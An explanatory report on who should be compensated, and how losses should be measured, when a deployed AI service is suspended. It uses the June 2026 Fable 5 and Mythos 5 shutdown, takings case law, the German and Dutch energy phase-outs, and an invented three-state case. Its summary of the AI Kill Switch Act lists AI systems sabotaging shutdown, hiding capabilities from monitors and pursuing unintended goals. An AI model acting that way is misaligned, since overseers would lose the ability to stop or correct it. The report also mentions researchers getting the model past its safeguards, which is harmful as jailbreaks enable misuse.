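# Compensation and side payments for suspending AI systems that people rely on

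## Who bears the cost when an AI service is suspended

Suspending an AI service means switching off a deployed model for a time, with the intention that it may return. A government can order a suspension, a provider (a firm that runs an AI service and sells or gives access to it) can choose one, or several states can agree on one. In each case the costs fall unevenly. The provider loses sales. Some customers can move to another model within an hour, while others have a month's work interrupted. Schemes that pay people who lose from a shutdown are familiar in fishing, electricity and chemicals, and their designers had to settle who has a claim, how to measure the loss and who pays. The only large AI case so far began in June 2026 and lasted 19 days.

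### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small set of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

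At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt running systems, that the government has neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis.

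Americans lost access even though the order, on its face, did not restrict them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. This technical limitation therefore determined who bore a large part of the cost.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that every other Claude model kept running, including Claude Opus 4.8, the newest of the less powerful ones. Rival companies' models stayed up too. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models, its own and other companies', could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, people lost access for very little reduction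 in danger. If the government was right to worry, their loss benefited everyone, and their case for payment looks different.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own products. Customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for its Glasswing partners at home and abroad. Anthropic had added a classifier to the restored service, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The classifier also flagged harmless coding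 and debugging requests more often than before, so some disruption to users continued after the suspension ended.

### Providers, dependent users and states

Anthropic's losses went beyond 19 days of sales. Earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Kahn pointed out that investors might doubt whether it could stay at the frontier if the government kept singling out its models. In October, its prospectus warned that government actions could cause lost revenue, disruption and reputational harm, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). FutureSearch, however, had forecast that half to three-quarters of the damage would reverse once the order ended.

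Providers that received no such order were also affected. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed its GPT 5.6 model that same month at the government's request, under protest. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, and that foreign customers might gradually switch to models made in their own countries. Losing those customers can do more harm than the sales lost during a suspension, since customers who have switched have little reason to return when service resumes.

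A dependent user is a person, business or public body that has arranged its work or life around the service. In June the loudest complaints came from people who defend computer systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. On 14 June more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, described companies that were using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers caught up. The loss from a delayed security fix is hard to price because it depends on whether an attack comes. If one does, the loss is large and may also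 fall on people who never had an account with Anthropic.

Few of these users can have depended heavily on Fable 5. Anthropic called it a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been out for three days, so hardly anyone can have rebuilt a business around it, and its predecessor was still available. The Glasswing partners were more plausibly dependent, since roughly fifty organisations had joined the programme by early April. The June suspension is therefore a good guide to who loses, but not to how much they could lose. A hospital that had run its record-keeping on one model for two years, with no older version to fall back on, would suffer much more than anyone did in June.

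Some of the harm abroad came from the lack of warning. In *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*, Birchall (2026) wrote for European executives about a shutdown that came with little notice. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had suddenly lost Fable 5. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports his remark and also shows that governments saw a loss of their own, separate from their citizens' losses. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, raised defence, because the most capable models are now used in drones and cyber security. Others raised dependence on foreign technology. The European Union relies on outside countries for more than 80 per cent of its technology, and the United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

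France responded partly through its AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body. The Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treats the episode as a real case of the "kill switch", meaning the immediate, controlled, remote suspension of all or part of a digital service. It cites a smaller precedent from October 2019, when Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. The Council called for more European computing power, public purchasing that favours European suppliers and a serious effort at frontier research. The politicians whom Nolan quotes wanted much the same, and none of them asked for money. Independence is expensive, however. The European Commission's technology package, announced on 3 June, nine days before the shutdown, aims at about €422 billion of investment over a decade, and the Commission has yet to confirm who will finance it.

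The state that orders a suspension also loses something. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that the United States might gain leverage in the short term, but that its allies might then reduce their reliance on American AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes mixed reactions among allies. Washington chose its loss and could end it, but London and Paris could do neither. Any assessment of losses should therefore count separately the states whose users lose a service through another government's order.

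### Why a suspension differs from a pause in development

Much of the public argument in 2026 was about slowing the creation of new models. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development on the same Saturday in September. Perez observes that such proposals leave open how to stop a system already in operation.

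Pausing AI development and suspending an AI service affect different people, and a model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), helps to show why. Gan studies a pause agreed by two rival countries and divides a laboratory's computing power into three shares: *i* for serving customers, *x* for research that makes models more capable, and *s* for safety research, with *i* + *x* + *s* = 1. A pause stops the capability research, so customers keep the models they have but get new ones later. A suspension cuts into *i*, so people lose a service they already use.

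A suspension also frees computer chips, and the suspension itself doesn't stop a laboratory from using them for research. In Gan's illustrative baseline, capability research uses 50 per cent of computing power, safety uses 5 per cent and customers use the remaining 45 per cent. The pace of progress rises with the square root of the capability research share, so moving all of the customers' share into capability research would speed up progress by a factor of √(0.95/0.50), or about 1.38. Suspending only the strongest models would free less computing power, and Gan's numbers describe a scenario, not any real company. Still, compensating a provider for lost sales would be a poor bargain for people who want a suspension for safety's sake if the provider used the freed chips to train its next model faster.

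No published work appears to set out a full scheme for compensating people who lose from an AI suspension. Among the nearest work, *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers take five steps: testing models for dangerous capabilities, pausing certain research when a model fails, notifying other developers so that they pause too, analysing the danger, and resuming only under set conditions. None of these steps is a payment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt to development but does not focus on deployed services. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and Clare, 2025) discusses moving gains between states, but those gains come from using AI, not from switching it off.

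Perez is the closest source on the law of stopping live AI systems, and finds little such law. Only seven of the forty laws, standards and company frameworks Perez reviewed contain a binding requirement to stop. None fully explains how to coordinate the interruption, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Perez proposes requiring firms to maintain the capacity to stop, creating emergency authority to order a stop, and giving supervisors access to the evidence. The proposal does not include compensation for people who lose out when a system is stopped.

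### Compensation, side payments and an invented case

Compensation is a payment to someone for a loss that the suspension causes. A side payment is a transfer from one party to an agreement to another, made so that the other will join or stay. People mix the two up. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty keeps most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk in favour of an AI treaty, calls those states' access to nuclear power a sort of "compensation". Strictly speaking, that access is a side payment in kind, because its purpose was to win their agreement. A British hospital that lost Fable 5 in June might deserve compensation, but nobody had a reason to offer it a side payment because nobody needed its consent. A government whose signature everyone needs may get a side payment even if it loses very little.

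In a hypothetical case, states A and B host AI providers. State C hosts none, but its firms, hospitals and ministries use services from A and B. The three states consider a mutual suspension, in which each would take part only if the others did. The providers' strongest models would go offline for 60 days, while older models stayed available. The strongest models earn $100 million a day in A and $20 million a day in B.

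Over 60 days, A's providers would forgo $6 billion of revenue and B's would forgo $1.2 billion. If each of the three states values the added safety at *v* billion dollars, the surplus (total benefit minus total cost) is 3*v* − 7.2 billion dollars, before counting users' losses. The surplus is positive when *v* exceeds 2.4, but A gains only if *v* exceeds 6. For values in between, the suspension would benefit the three states as a group, but A refuses to sign. B has little reason to suspend its services alone, because its customers could switch to A's models.

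A side payment can cover A's shortfall of 6 − *v*. B comes out ahead by *v* − 1.2 and C by *v*, so together they can cover the shortfall exactly when *v* is at least 2.4, which is also the point at which the suspension becomes worthwhile in total. Without a transfer, the state that gains least decides whether the suspension happens. Gan's condition for a pause is similar. Cooperation is supportable when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than the smaller of the two countries' gains, so a large gain for one country can't make up for a small gain for the other unless some of it is transferred.

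In the game theory paper *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), a player's payments to any group of others cannot exceed what the player would lose, in the worst case, if that group abandoned the agreed plan. A player who paid more would do better to stop paying. Below that limit, the parties can bargain over the amount, but the arrangement can also be abused. If B switches off first and cannot easily switch back on, A can demand better terms, which economists call hold-up. If A's firms expect payment for every day of lost sales, they have a reason to build more of whatever earns the payment, which is moral hazard.

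The $6 billion in revenue is also the wrong amount to pay, because a suspended provider saves on electricity and chips, and some of its customers keep paying for its older models. The incremental cost, which is the extra cost of complying minus these offsets, is smaller than the revenue, perhaps much smaller. Users' losses raise the total cost, and they matter most for C. If C pays nothing, it is free riding, because it gains safety without sharing the cost to A and B. But C's hospitals and firms lose a service that C does not control, so C may owe A a side payment while its own users have a claim to compensation.

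## Deciding whether anyone is owed compensation

C's hospitals and A's providers could ask whether a government is legally obliged to pay them, and whether it ought to pay them anyway. The answers often differ. An American court would probably reject claims from most people who suffered losses from a suspension like the one in June 2026, but some of them have a good moral case. A government that designs a payment scheme can choose to include people whom no court would compensate.

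### What American law asks

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". If the government seizes a field to build a road, it pays the market value. A suspension is harder to classify because the provider keeps its model, chips and staff, and loses only the right to sell. Courts accept that a restriction can go far enough to amount to a taking, which they call a regulatory taking.

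The usual test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The Supreme Court held that New York did not have to compensate a railway company for stopping it from building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. It considered the size of the owner's economic loss, how far the restriction upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. An action that spreads burdens and benefits across many people is less likely to count as a taking than one that occupies somebody's building. The Court gave no formula for weighing these factors, so judges decide case by case.

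Expectations often matter most, as *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) shows. Monsanto had to give the government safety data to register its pesticides. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so the Supreme Court held that disclosing such data submitted in those years could be a taking. Congress then changed the law to permit some use and disclosure, and Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted afterwards because it knew the terms. By the same reasoning, a provider that releases a model after Congress has created a power to suspend it will have a weaker claim than one that released its model before.

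Takings claims over temporary restrictions rarely succeed. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners challenged a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe, arguing that any complete ban on use, however short, required payment. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that courts should judge such cases by the *Penn Central* factors, though it suggested that they should be sceptical of a halt of more than a year. The June suspension lasted 19 days, well under a year.

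### The reprocessing plant at Barnwell

The closest American precedent for stopping a risky technology at home to win restraint abroad concerns nuclear fuel. In December 1970 Allied-General Nuclear Services obtained a permit to build a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, to separate plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel for reuse in power stations. The government had encouraged private firms to enter this business. But plutonium can also be used in bombs, and in 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reprocessing plant. In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed such plants, stopped considering Allied-General's application that December, when the plant was nearly complete.

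In *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*, a company that had built a nuclear reprocessing plant sued for $500 million. Judge Yannello accepted that the government had given up domestic reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" to further international agreement on non-proliferation. Allied-General had therefore lost its business partly so that other countries would restrain theirs, which puts it in nearly the same position as a provider in a mutual suspension of AI systems. The company still lost the case, because the law requiring a licence was in force before it built the plant and already required the Commission to refuse any licence that would endanger the country's defence or the public's safety. Yannello also held that a company suing for a taking concedes, for that suit, that the government's action was valid, so a company that thinks the order unlawful has to challenge it elsewhere.

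The appeal court agreed in February 1988. According to the Justice Department's brief in *Allied-General Nuclear Services, et al., Petitioners v. United States of America*, written to defend that result, the court had two independent grounds. The first was that nobody has a right to use property in a way that injures public safety. The second was that Allied-General had built the plant knowing it might never get a licence to run it. Officials had urged the company on, which the court called "jawboning", but had made no promise and signed no contract. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

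A government that suspended an AI model could rely on the public-safety ground. The licensing ground would help it less, because Allied-General never had permission to operate, whereas Anthropic needed no licence to sell Fable 5 and was already selling it lawfully when it lost the product. A provider in Anthropic's position has a better argument about expectations than Allied-General had, though its loss from a short suspension would be small.

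Businesses that depended on the Barnwell plant had an even weaker position. NL Industries had built a costly fleet of equipment to carry spent fuel to Barnwell, which became useless when the plant could not open. In *NL Industries, Inc. v. the United States*, Judge Nichols (1988) held that losing a customer is not a taking. He relied on *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States*, a 1923 Supreme Court decision. Omnia had a contract to buy steel at a good price, but lost it when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output in the First World War. The Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel and not Omnia's contract. A firm that loses its AI model is in Omnia's position, as a buyer cut off from its supplier. NL's separate claim that the government had broken an implied contract did survive and went back to the trial court, so a contract with the government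 can give a business a claim even when the Constitution does not.

### The Legion lawsuit

One dependent user went to court over the June suspension. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the judge to cancel the directive and planned to seek an injunction to stop its enforcement in the meantime. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company can't win back the competitive position it loses during a suspension.

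According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under export-control, emergency-powers and administrative law. Neither outlet reported a demand for money. That fits how American law divides such cases. The Administrative Procedure Act, one of the statutes that Legion invoked, lets people ask a court to cancel an unlawful order but not to award damages. Anyone seeking compensation for a taking usually has to go to the Court of Federal Claims and, as Yannello explained, accept there that the order was valid.

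The government lifted its controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Its lawyers announced this in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer said the case had been about whether an agency can cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question. A user who sues over a short suspension can be left with its losses and no judgment, because the suspension can end before a court rules.

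*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises affected companies to keep records of when they lost access and which model they used instead. This is compliance advice, but any later compensation scheme would need the same records.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A later bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give the government an explicit power to stop AI systems. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

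The emergency power would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- An AI system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- An AI system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
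- An AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The list excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Researchers prompted the June directive by bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, which does not obviously fit any of the four items on the list. The government might still have needed its export powers to act.

After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and warn users where practicable. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared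 with $2 million a day for other breaches. In the invented case, A's strongest models earn $100 million a day, so a single provider that earned all of it could pay the maximum fine and still earn more than it paid. The bill also allows the government to seek a court order, which would matter more to such a firm.

The bill provides no payment to providers or users. It does call for the Secretary to consider rules that would move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model, and to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Such rules would reduce losses without compensating anyone for them. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Act requires just compensation if the government itself occupies or operates a private nuclear facility. Claims under the Takings Clause would still be possible, but the bill would weaken them for any model that a company released after the bill became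 law.

Newer proposals have so far taken the same approach. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a summary published by Bureau of AI in November 2026, describes three, none of which was law at the time. California's recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The SAFE AI Act, a federal outline by three members of the House, would create a targeted power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The updated FRONTIER Act concentrates on reporting, outside scrutiny and penalties. The summary mentions no payment to people who lose from a shutdown. However, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026).

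### Two European answers

European courts have more room than American ones to order something between full payment and nothing. Germany's nuclear exit is the best example. In 2002 Germany decided to phase out nuclear power and capped how much more electricity each plant could produce. In December 2010 a new government raised the caps enough to extend the plants' lives by twelve years on average. The Fukushima disaster followed three months later, and by the summer of 2011 Germany had cancelled the extension and set fixed closing dates.

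The power companies complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. According to the court's summary of its judgment, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the companies had not suffered an expropriation, because the state had acquired nothing from them. In the United States, that kind of finding usually ends a claim unless the owner can show a regulatory taking. The German court also considered whether the law struck a fair balance between the owners and the public. It accepted the early exit, even though Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German plants, and refused compensation for the cancelled twelve-year extension. The extension was a political gift that the companies had done nothing to earn, and they had held it too briefly to adapt to it permanently.

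The court did find for the companies on two smaller points. Two of them could no longer generate all the electricity that the 2002 law had allowed them, and that allowance had been compensation for giving up unlimited operation. Companies had also invested in their plants between 8 December 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the government announced a moratorium. The government had encouraged those investments and then reversed itself within the same parliamentary term, so the court required some settlement for those that had become worthless. Money was not the only possible remedy. The judges observed that different closing dates for individual plants could have let the companies generate their full allowance without delaying the final exit.

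Germany's parliament first tried to meet the court's demands with a 2018 law, which would have paid up to €1 billion according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) announced that the legislature had still not met its obligation. In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.428 billion. Clean Energy Wire lists €1.425 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON's subsidiary PreussenElektra. Greentech Media reported that the two smaller payments were for investments made around the 2010 extension, while most of the rest was for electricity that the companies could no longer sell. In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, according to the German government's *Compensation for the phaseout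 of nuclear power*.

The Netherlands paid nothing for closing its newer coal plants. RWE and Uniper opened coal-fired power stations there in 2015 and 2016, expecting them to run for about 40 years. A 2019 law banned the use of coal to generate electricity from 2030 at the latest. RWE claimed €1.4 billion. DutchNews.nl (2022) put Uniper's claim at €1 billion, although BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Uniper had never disclosed a figure.

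Levashova (2023), in *Climate Litigation and Responsible Business Conduct in the Dutch District Court*, recounts that the companies challenged the Dutch coal ban under the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter. They argued that the state had invited them to build the plants. The government answered that the plants were already losing money and that the owners wanted the public to pay for a bad investment. On 30 November 2022 the district court in The Hague held that the ban interfered with the companies' property, but lawfully and proportionately. It reasoned that the government was pursuing European climate goals in good faith and had taken enough account of the owners' interests, and that the owners should have foreseen such a ban. Both companies appealed, according to SOMO's *RWE’s arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible*,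 which also reports that separate arbitration cases had already cost Dutch taxpayers €5.4 million.

The German and Dutch cases came out differently largely because of what each government had led owners to expect. The German government extended the plants' lives and then shortened them within months. The Dutch government gave more than ten years' notice of a change that climate policy had already made likely. Both courts allowed a government to end an industry without paying for all of its lost future profits. The June suspension came with only hours of notice, so on this reasoning the people it harmed have a stronger complaint about lack of warning than the Dutch coal companies did, but a far weaker one about the size of their losses.

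### When paying is fair, and what it encourages

Legal doctrine leaves open why a state should compensate people who lose from its lawful and useful acts. The most influential answer comes from the Harvard law professor Frank Michelman, whose *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967) compares two costs. Settlement costs are the time, effort and money needed to work out who lost what and pay them. Demoralisation costs arise when the state does not pay. They include the distress that losers and their sympathisers feel at going uncompensated, and the future production lost when people stop investing because they fear the same treatment. Michelman argues that the state should act only if the gain exceeds the smaller of the two costs, and should pay compensation if settlement costs are the smaller.

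The rule explains why a scheme might compensate some losses and not others. If a million subscribers each lose $30 and checking a claim costs $40, administering the payments would cost more than the subscribers lost. Settling with a hospital that has one large, well-documented loss is cheap, and if the hospital goes unpaid, other hospitals may refuse to use AI services that the state can switch off.

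Demoralisation is hard to measure, though, and it depends on what people already expect. Users who have never expected payment may not feel especially wronged when they receive none, so the rule could reward whoever protests loudest. Michelman also offered a test that a user can apply without measuring anyone's distress. Refusing payment is fair if the losers could see that consistently refusing in such cases would, over the long run, leave people like them better off than consistently paying.

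*The Taking of Land* (1984), by Lawrence Blume, Daniel Rubinfeld and Perry Shapiro, showed that owners invest too much when they know the state will pay the full value of whatever it takes. Suppose a provider that spends *K* million dollars on a model will earn 20√*K* million from it, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the state stops the model before it earns anything. Without compensation, the provider maximises 0.8 × 20√*K* − *K* by spending $64 million. With full compensation, it collects 20√*K* either way, so it ignores the risk and spends $100 million. Society's expected net return, even leaving out the danger that prompted the suspension, falls from $64 million to $60 million. If the payment did not depend on *K*, the provider would still spend $64 million.

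This result is a good reason not to pay providers in proportion to their sales, but it depends on the state properly weighing the losses a suspension causes. Officials who pay nothing for those losses may suspend services too readily, and having to pay would make them more careful. The example also assumes that the chance of suspension stays at 20 per cent whatever the provider does. If governments hesitate to switch off services that hospitals rely on, a provider with no right to compensation can protect itself by becoming indispensable, which would make a later suspension much more harmful.

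Louis Kaplow argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) that a change in the law is a business risk like a change in consumer taste or the arrival of a better competitor. Governments do not usually compensate firms for such risks, and firms that bear them will prepare by diversifying, buying insurance or investing less in things that a future law might ban. Compensation reduces their incentive to do so. It also treats losers and winners differently, since a rival that gains customers during a suspension keeps the profit.

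Kaplow's argument against compensation works best for large companies with many shareholders, who can spread their risks. It is weaker for a small clinic that uses one AI system and can't spread its risk. An insurer would also struggle to cover a suspension, because all of a model's customers would claim on the same day. Kaplow would reply that a state acting as insurer faces the same difficulty and gives users the same reason to stop preparing. That is a fair point about users who could have kept a second model ready. But the state, unlike a market, decides when the loss happens, and if it never pays, it has less reason to check whether its order is necessary.

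These theories agree most readily that a provider should not be compensated when its own system caused the danger. Compensation would subsidise the danger, and few observers would feel threatened by a refusal unless they were doing the same thing. The appeal court's public-safety ground in the Barnwell case supports the same conclusion. But it is not always clear what caused the danger. According to the law firm Steptoe, the technique behind the June order got Fable 5, in one case, to show how someone could abuse a security flaw. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same flaws, its model was no more a cause of the danger than models that stayed on sale, and Anthropic had a better case for compensation.

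A provider that did not cause the danger may lose its service simply because an agreement covers every strong model. Kaplow would still refuse payment if the risk was obvious when the provider invested. Michelman's reasoning supports payment, because the firm carries a burden for everybody's benefit and its accounts make the loss easy to establish. The incentive argument suggests a fixed sum rather than a share of lost sales.

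Users are usually not at fault for a suspension they had no say in, but they did choose how much to rely on the service. Full payment would encourage them to build everything around one model and drop their fallbacks, which is Kaplow's worry. Refusing all payment would punish people who had no practical alternative, such as patients whose hospital made the choice for them. A limited payment toward the cost of switching, for users who took reasonable precautions, would address Kaplow's worry without leaving those people with nothing.

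### A test for a particular claim

Fault should be considered first, because it can settle a provider's claim by itself. If a provider's model did the harm, or the provider broke its own safety commitments, the state should not compensate it for the time needed to fix the problem. The provider's fault does not count against its users, and may allow them to claim compensation from the provider instead of the taxpayer.

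A claim depends partly on what the claimant could have foreseen when they committed their money. It is weaker if a statute, licence condition or contract term allowed for suspension, and stronger if officials encouraged the investment, especially if the state changed course soon afterwards, as Germany did. The claim also depends on whether the claimant could have reduced the risk cheaply. A firm that could have kept an older model running for a small fee has a weaker claim than one that had no substitute.

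The length of a suspension should be judged against the useful life of what the claimant lost. Sixty days is short compared with the life of a building plot, but it is a third of the commercial life of a model that will sell for only six months. Advance warning makes a suspension shorter in practice, because users can finish urgent work and move the rest before it begins.

The last consideration is who benefits from the suspension. If it protects the same people who lose the service, their added safety makes up for part of the loss. A claim is stronger when most of the benefit goes to others, who are then the natural ones to pay the compensation. Yannello's finding that the government used Barnwell as a bargaining chip made no difference in court, but in fairness it should have counted in the company's favour.

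In the invented case, people with similar losses have different claims under the four questions. If a model made in A caused the alarm, the model's provider has no claim, even though it loses part of A's $6 billion in revenue. A may still need its side payment, whatever its firms deserve. A provider in B whose model caused no trouble has a moderate claim to a fixed sum, and a stronger one if it invested before anyone discussed a suspension. Most of C's users can use the older models that stay available, so their claim covers little more than the cost of switching. A hospital in C that cannot switch, through no fault of its own, has the strongest claim in the case, but an American court that followed *Omnia* would probably award it nothing.

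## Measuring the loss

Even the hospital in C, which has the strongest claim in the invented case, would have to put a figure on its loss. A loss is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the service had stayed on. The hospital can document what happened, but somebody has to estimate the alternative, and a claimant has a reason to estimate its loss on the high side. Providers' losses are easier to assess than users' because providers keep detailed accounts of sales and costs.

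### What a provider loses

The calculation starts with the revenue that the suspended models would have earned. Some of it moves to the provider's models that are still running, so the assessor subtracts that. The assessor then subtracts the running costs that the provider avoids on the sales it really does lose:

L = R × (1 − m) × (1 − a)

Here R is the forgone revenue, m is the share of it that moves to other models, and a is the avoided cost as a share of the revenue that remains lost. In the invented case, A's providers forgo $6 billion over 60 days. If 40 per cent moves to older models, $2.4 billion comes back and $3.6 billion in revenue is lost. If half of that is avoided cost, the net loss is $1.8 billion. The same steps reduce B's $1.2 billion to $0.72 billion and then to $0.36 billion. C hosts no providers, so it has no loss of this kind. The net loss is an incremental cost, which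 is what the ozone treaty's fund bases its payments on.

A provider can argue about all three inputs. R depends on how fast sales were growing, and the invented case assumes they were flat. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reported annualised revenue of $47 billion for Anthropic, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, a doubling about every nine weeks. If sales of A's strongest models were growing that fast from $100 million a day, 60 days of sales would come to about $8.5 billion. A real scheme would do better to fix the baseline before any suspension, when nobody yet knows which forecast will pay best.

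Comparing revenue with a forecast proves little about the loss from a shutdown. Before Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were shut down, Anthropic expected $10.9 billion of revenue in the June quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by MediaPost. Fortune (2026) later reported a preliminary figure of more than $11.5 billion, although both models had been off for the last 18 days of the quarter. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so the total mostly reflects demand for other models and is not evidence that the shutdown raised sales.

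A claimant could make the opposite mistake with the next quarter. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue rose to $17 billion but growth slowed. The company could blame some of the slowdown on June, but it had other disputes with Washington that year. In February the president had told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Defence Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk. The prospectus warnings that Business Standard described cover these events together and give no separate figure for June.

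The share that moves, m, depends on relative prices. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens (tokens are fragments of text, often a short word) and Opus 4.8 cost $25, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*. A customer who moves all of its work to Opus 4.8 therefore pays half as much. If A's prices have the same ratio, 80 per cent of the work must move for 40 per cent of revenue to move, so the invented figure depends on most customers finding the older models good enough. Subscribers also complicate the estimate. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in its subscriptions at no extra charge until 22 June, so for the first ten days of the shutdown it lost extra sales only from customers who paid by use.

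Avoided cost, a, may be smaller than it looks. A provider that owns its chips saves electricity when they stand idle, but one that rents capacity saves only what it can cancel in time. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity at $895.4 billion. Anthropic could let a short-term rental lapse during a 60-day suspension, but would have to keep paying under most long contracts. If A's providers avoided costs worth 10 per cent of their lost revenue instead of 50 per cent, their loss would be $3.24 billion, not $1.8 billion. An assessor should also subtract whatever the freed chips earn in research or on the rental market, or the scheme will overcompensate the provider.

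### What the formula leaves out

Some customers never return. If A permanently loses 5 per cent of its strongest models' sales, it loses $5 million a day in revenue, or $2.5 million after running costs. Over a year, that adds about $0.9 billion to a loss of $1.8 billion. The proportion should be lower in a mutual suspension, because B's strongest models are also off and customers have fewer alternatives.

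A provider can also lose its lead. Two providers that stop together keep their positions relative to each other, but a third outside the agreement catches up with both. The formula leaves out this loss, and a lead matters more in bargaining between states than in a provider's accounts.

The cost of capital, meaning the return that investors demand, is easy to count twice. A provider that borrowed to train a model owes interest while the model earns nothing, and it may want to claim that interest on top of lost profit. But the provider would have paid the interest out of the lost sales, so L already includes it. L does not include the chance that investors will demand a higher return afterwards, having seen a government switch off the product. On $50 billion of new money, an extra half a percentage point costs $250 million a year.

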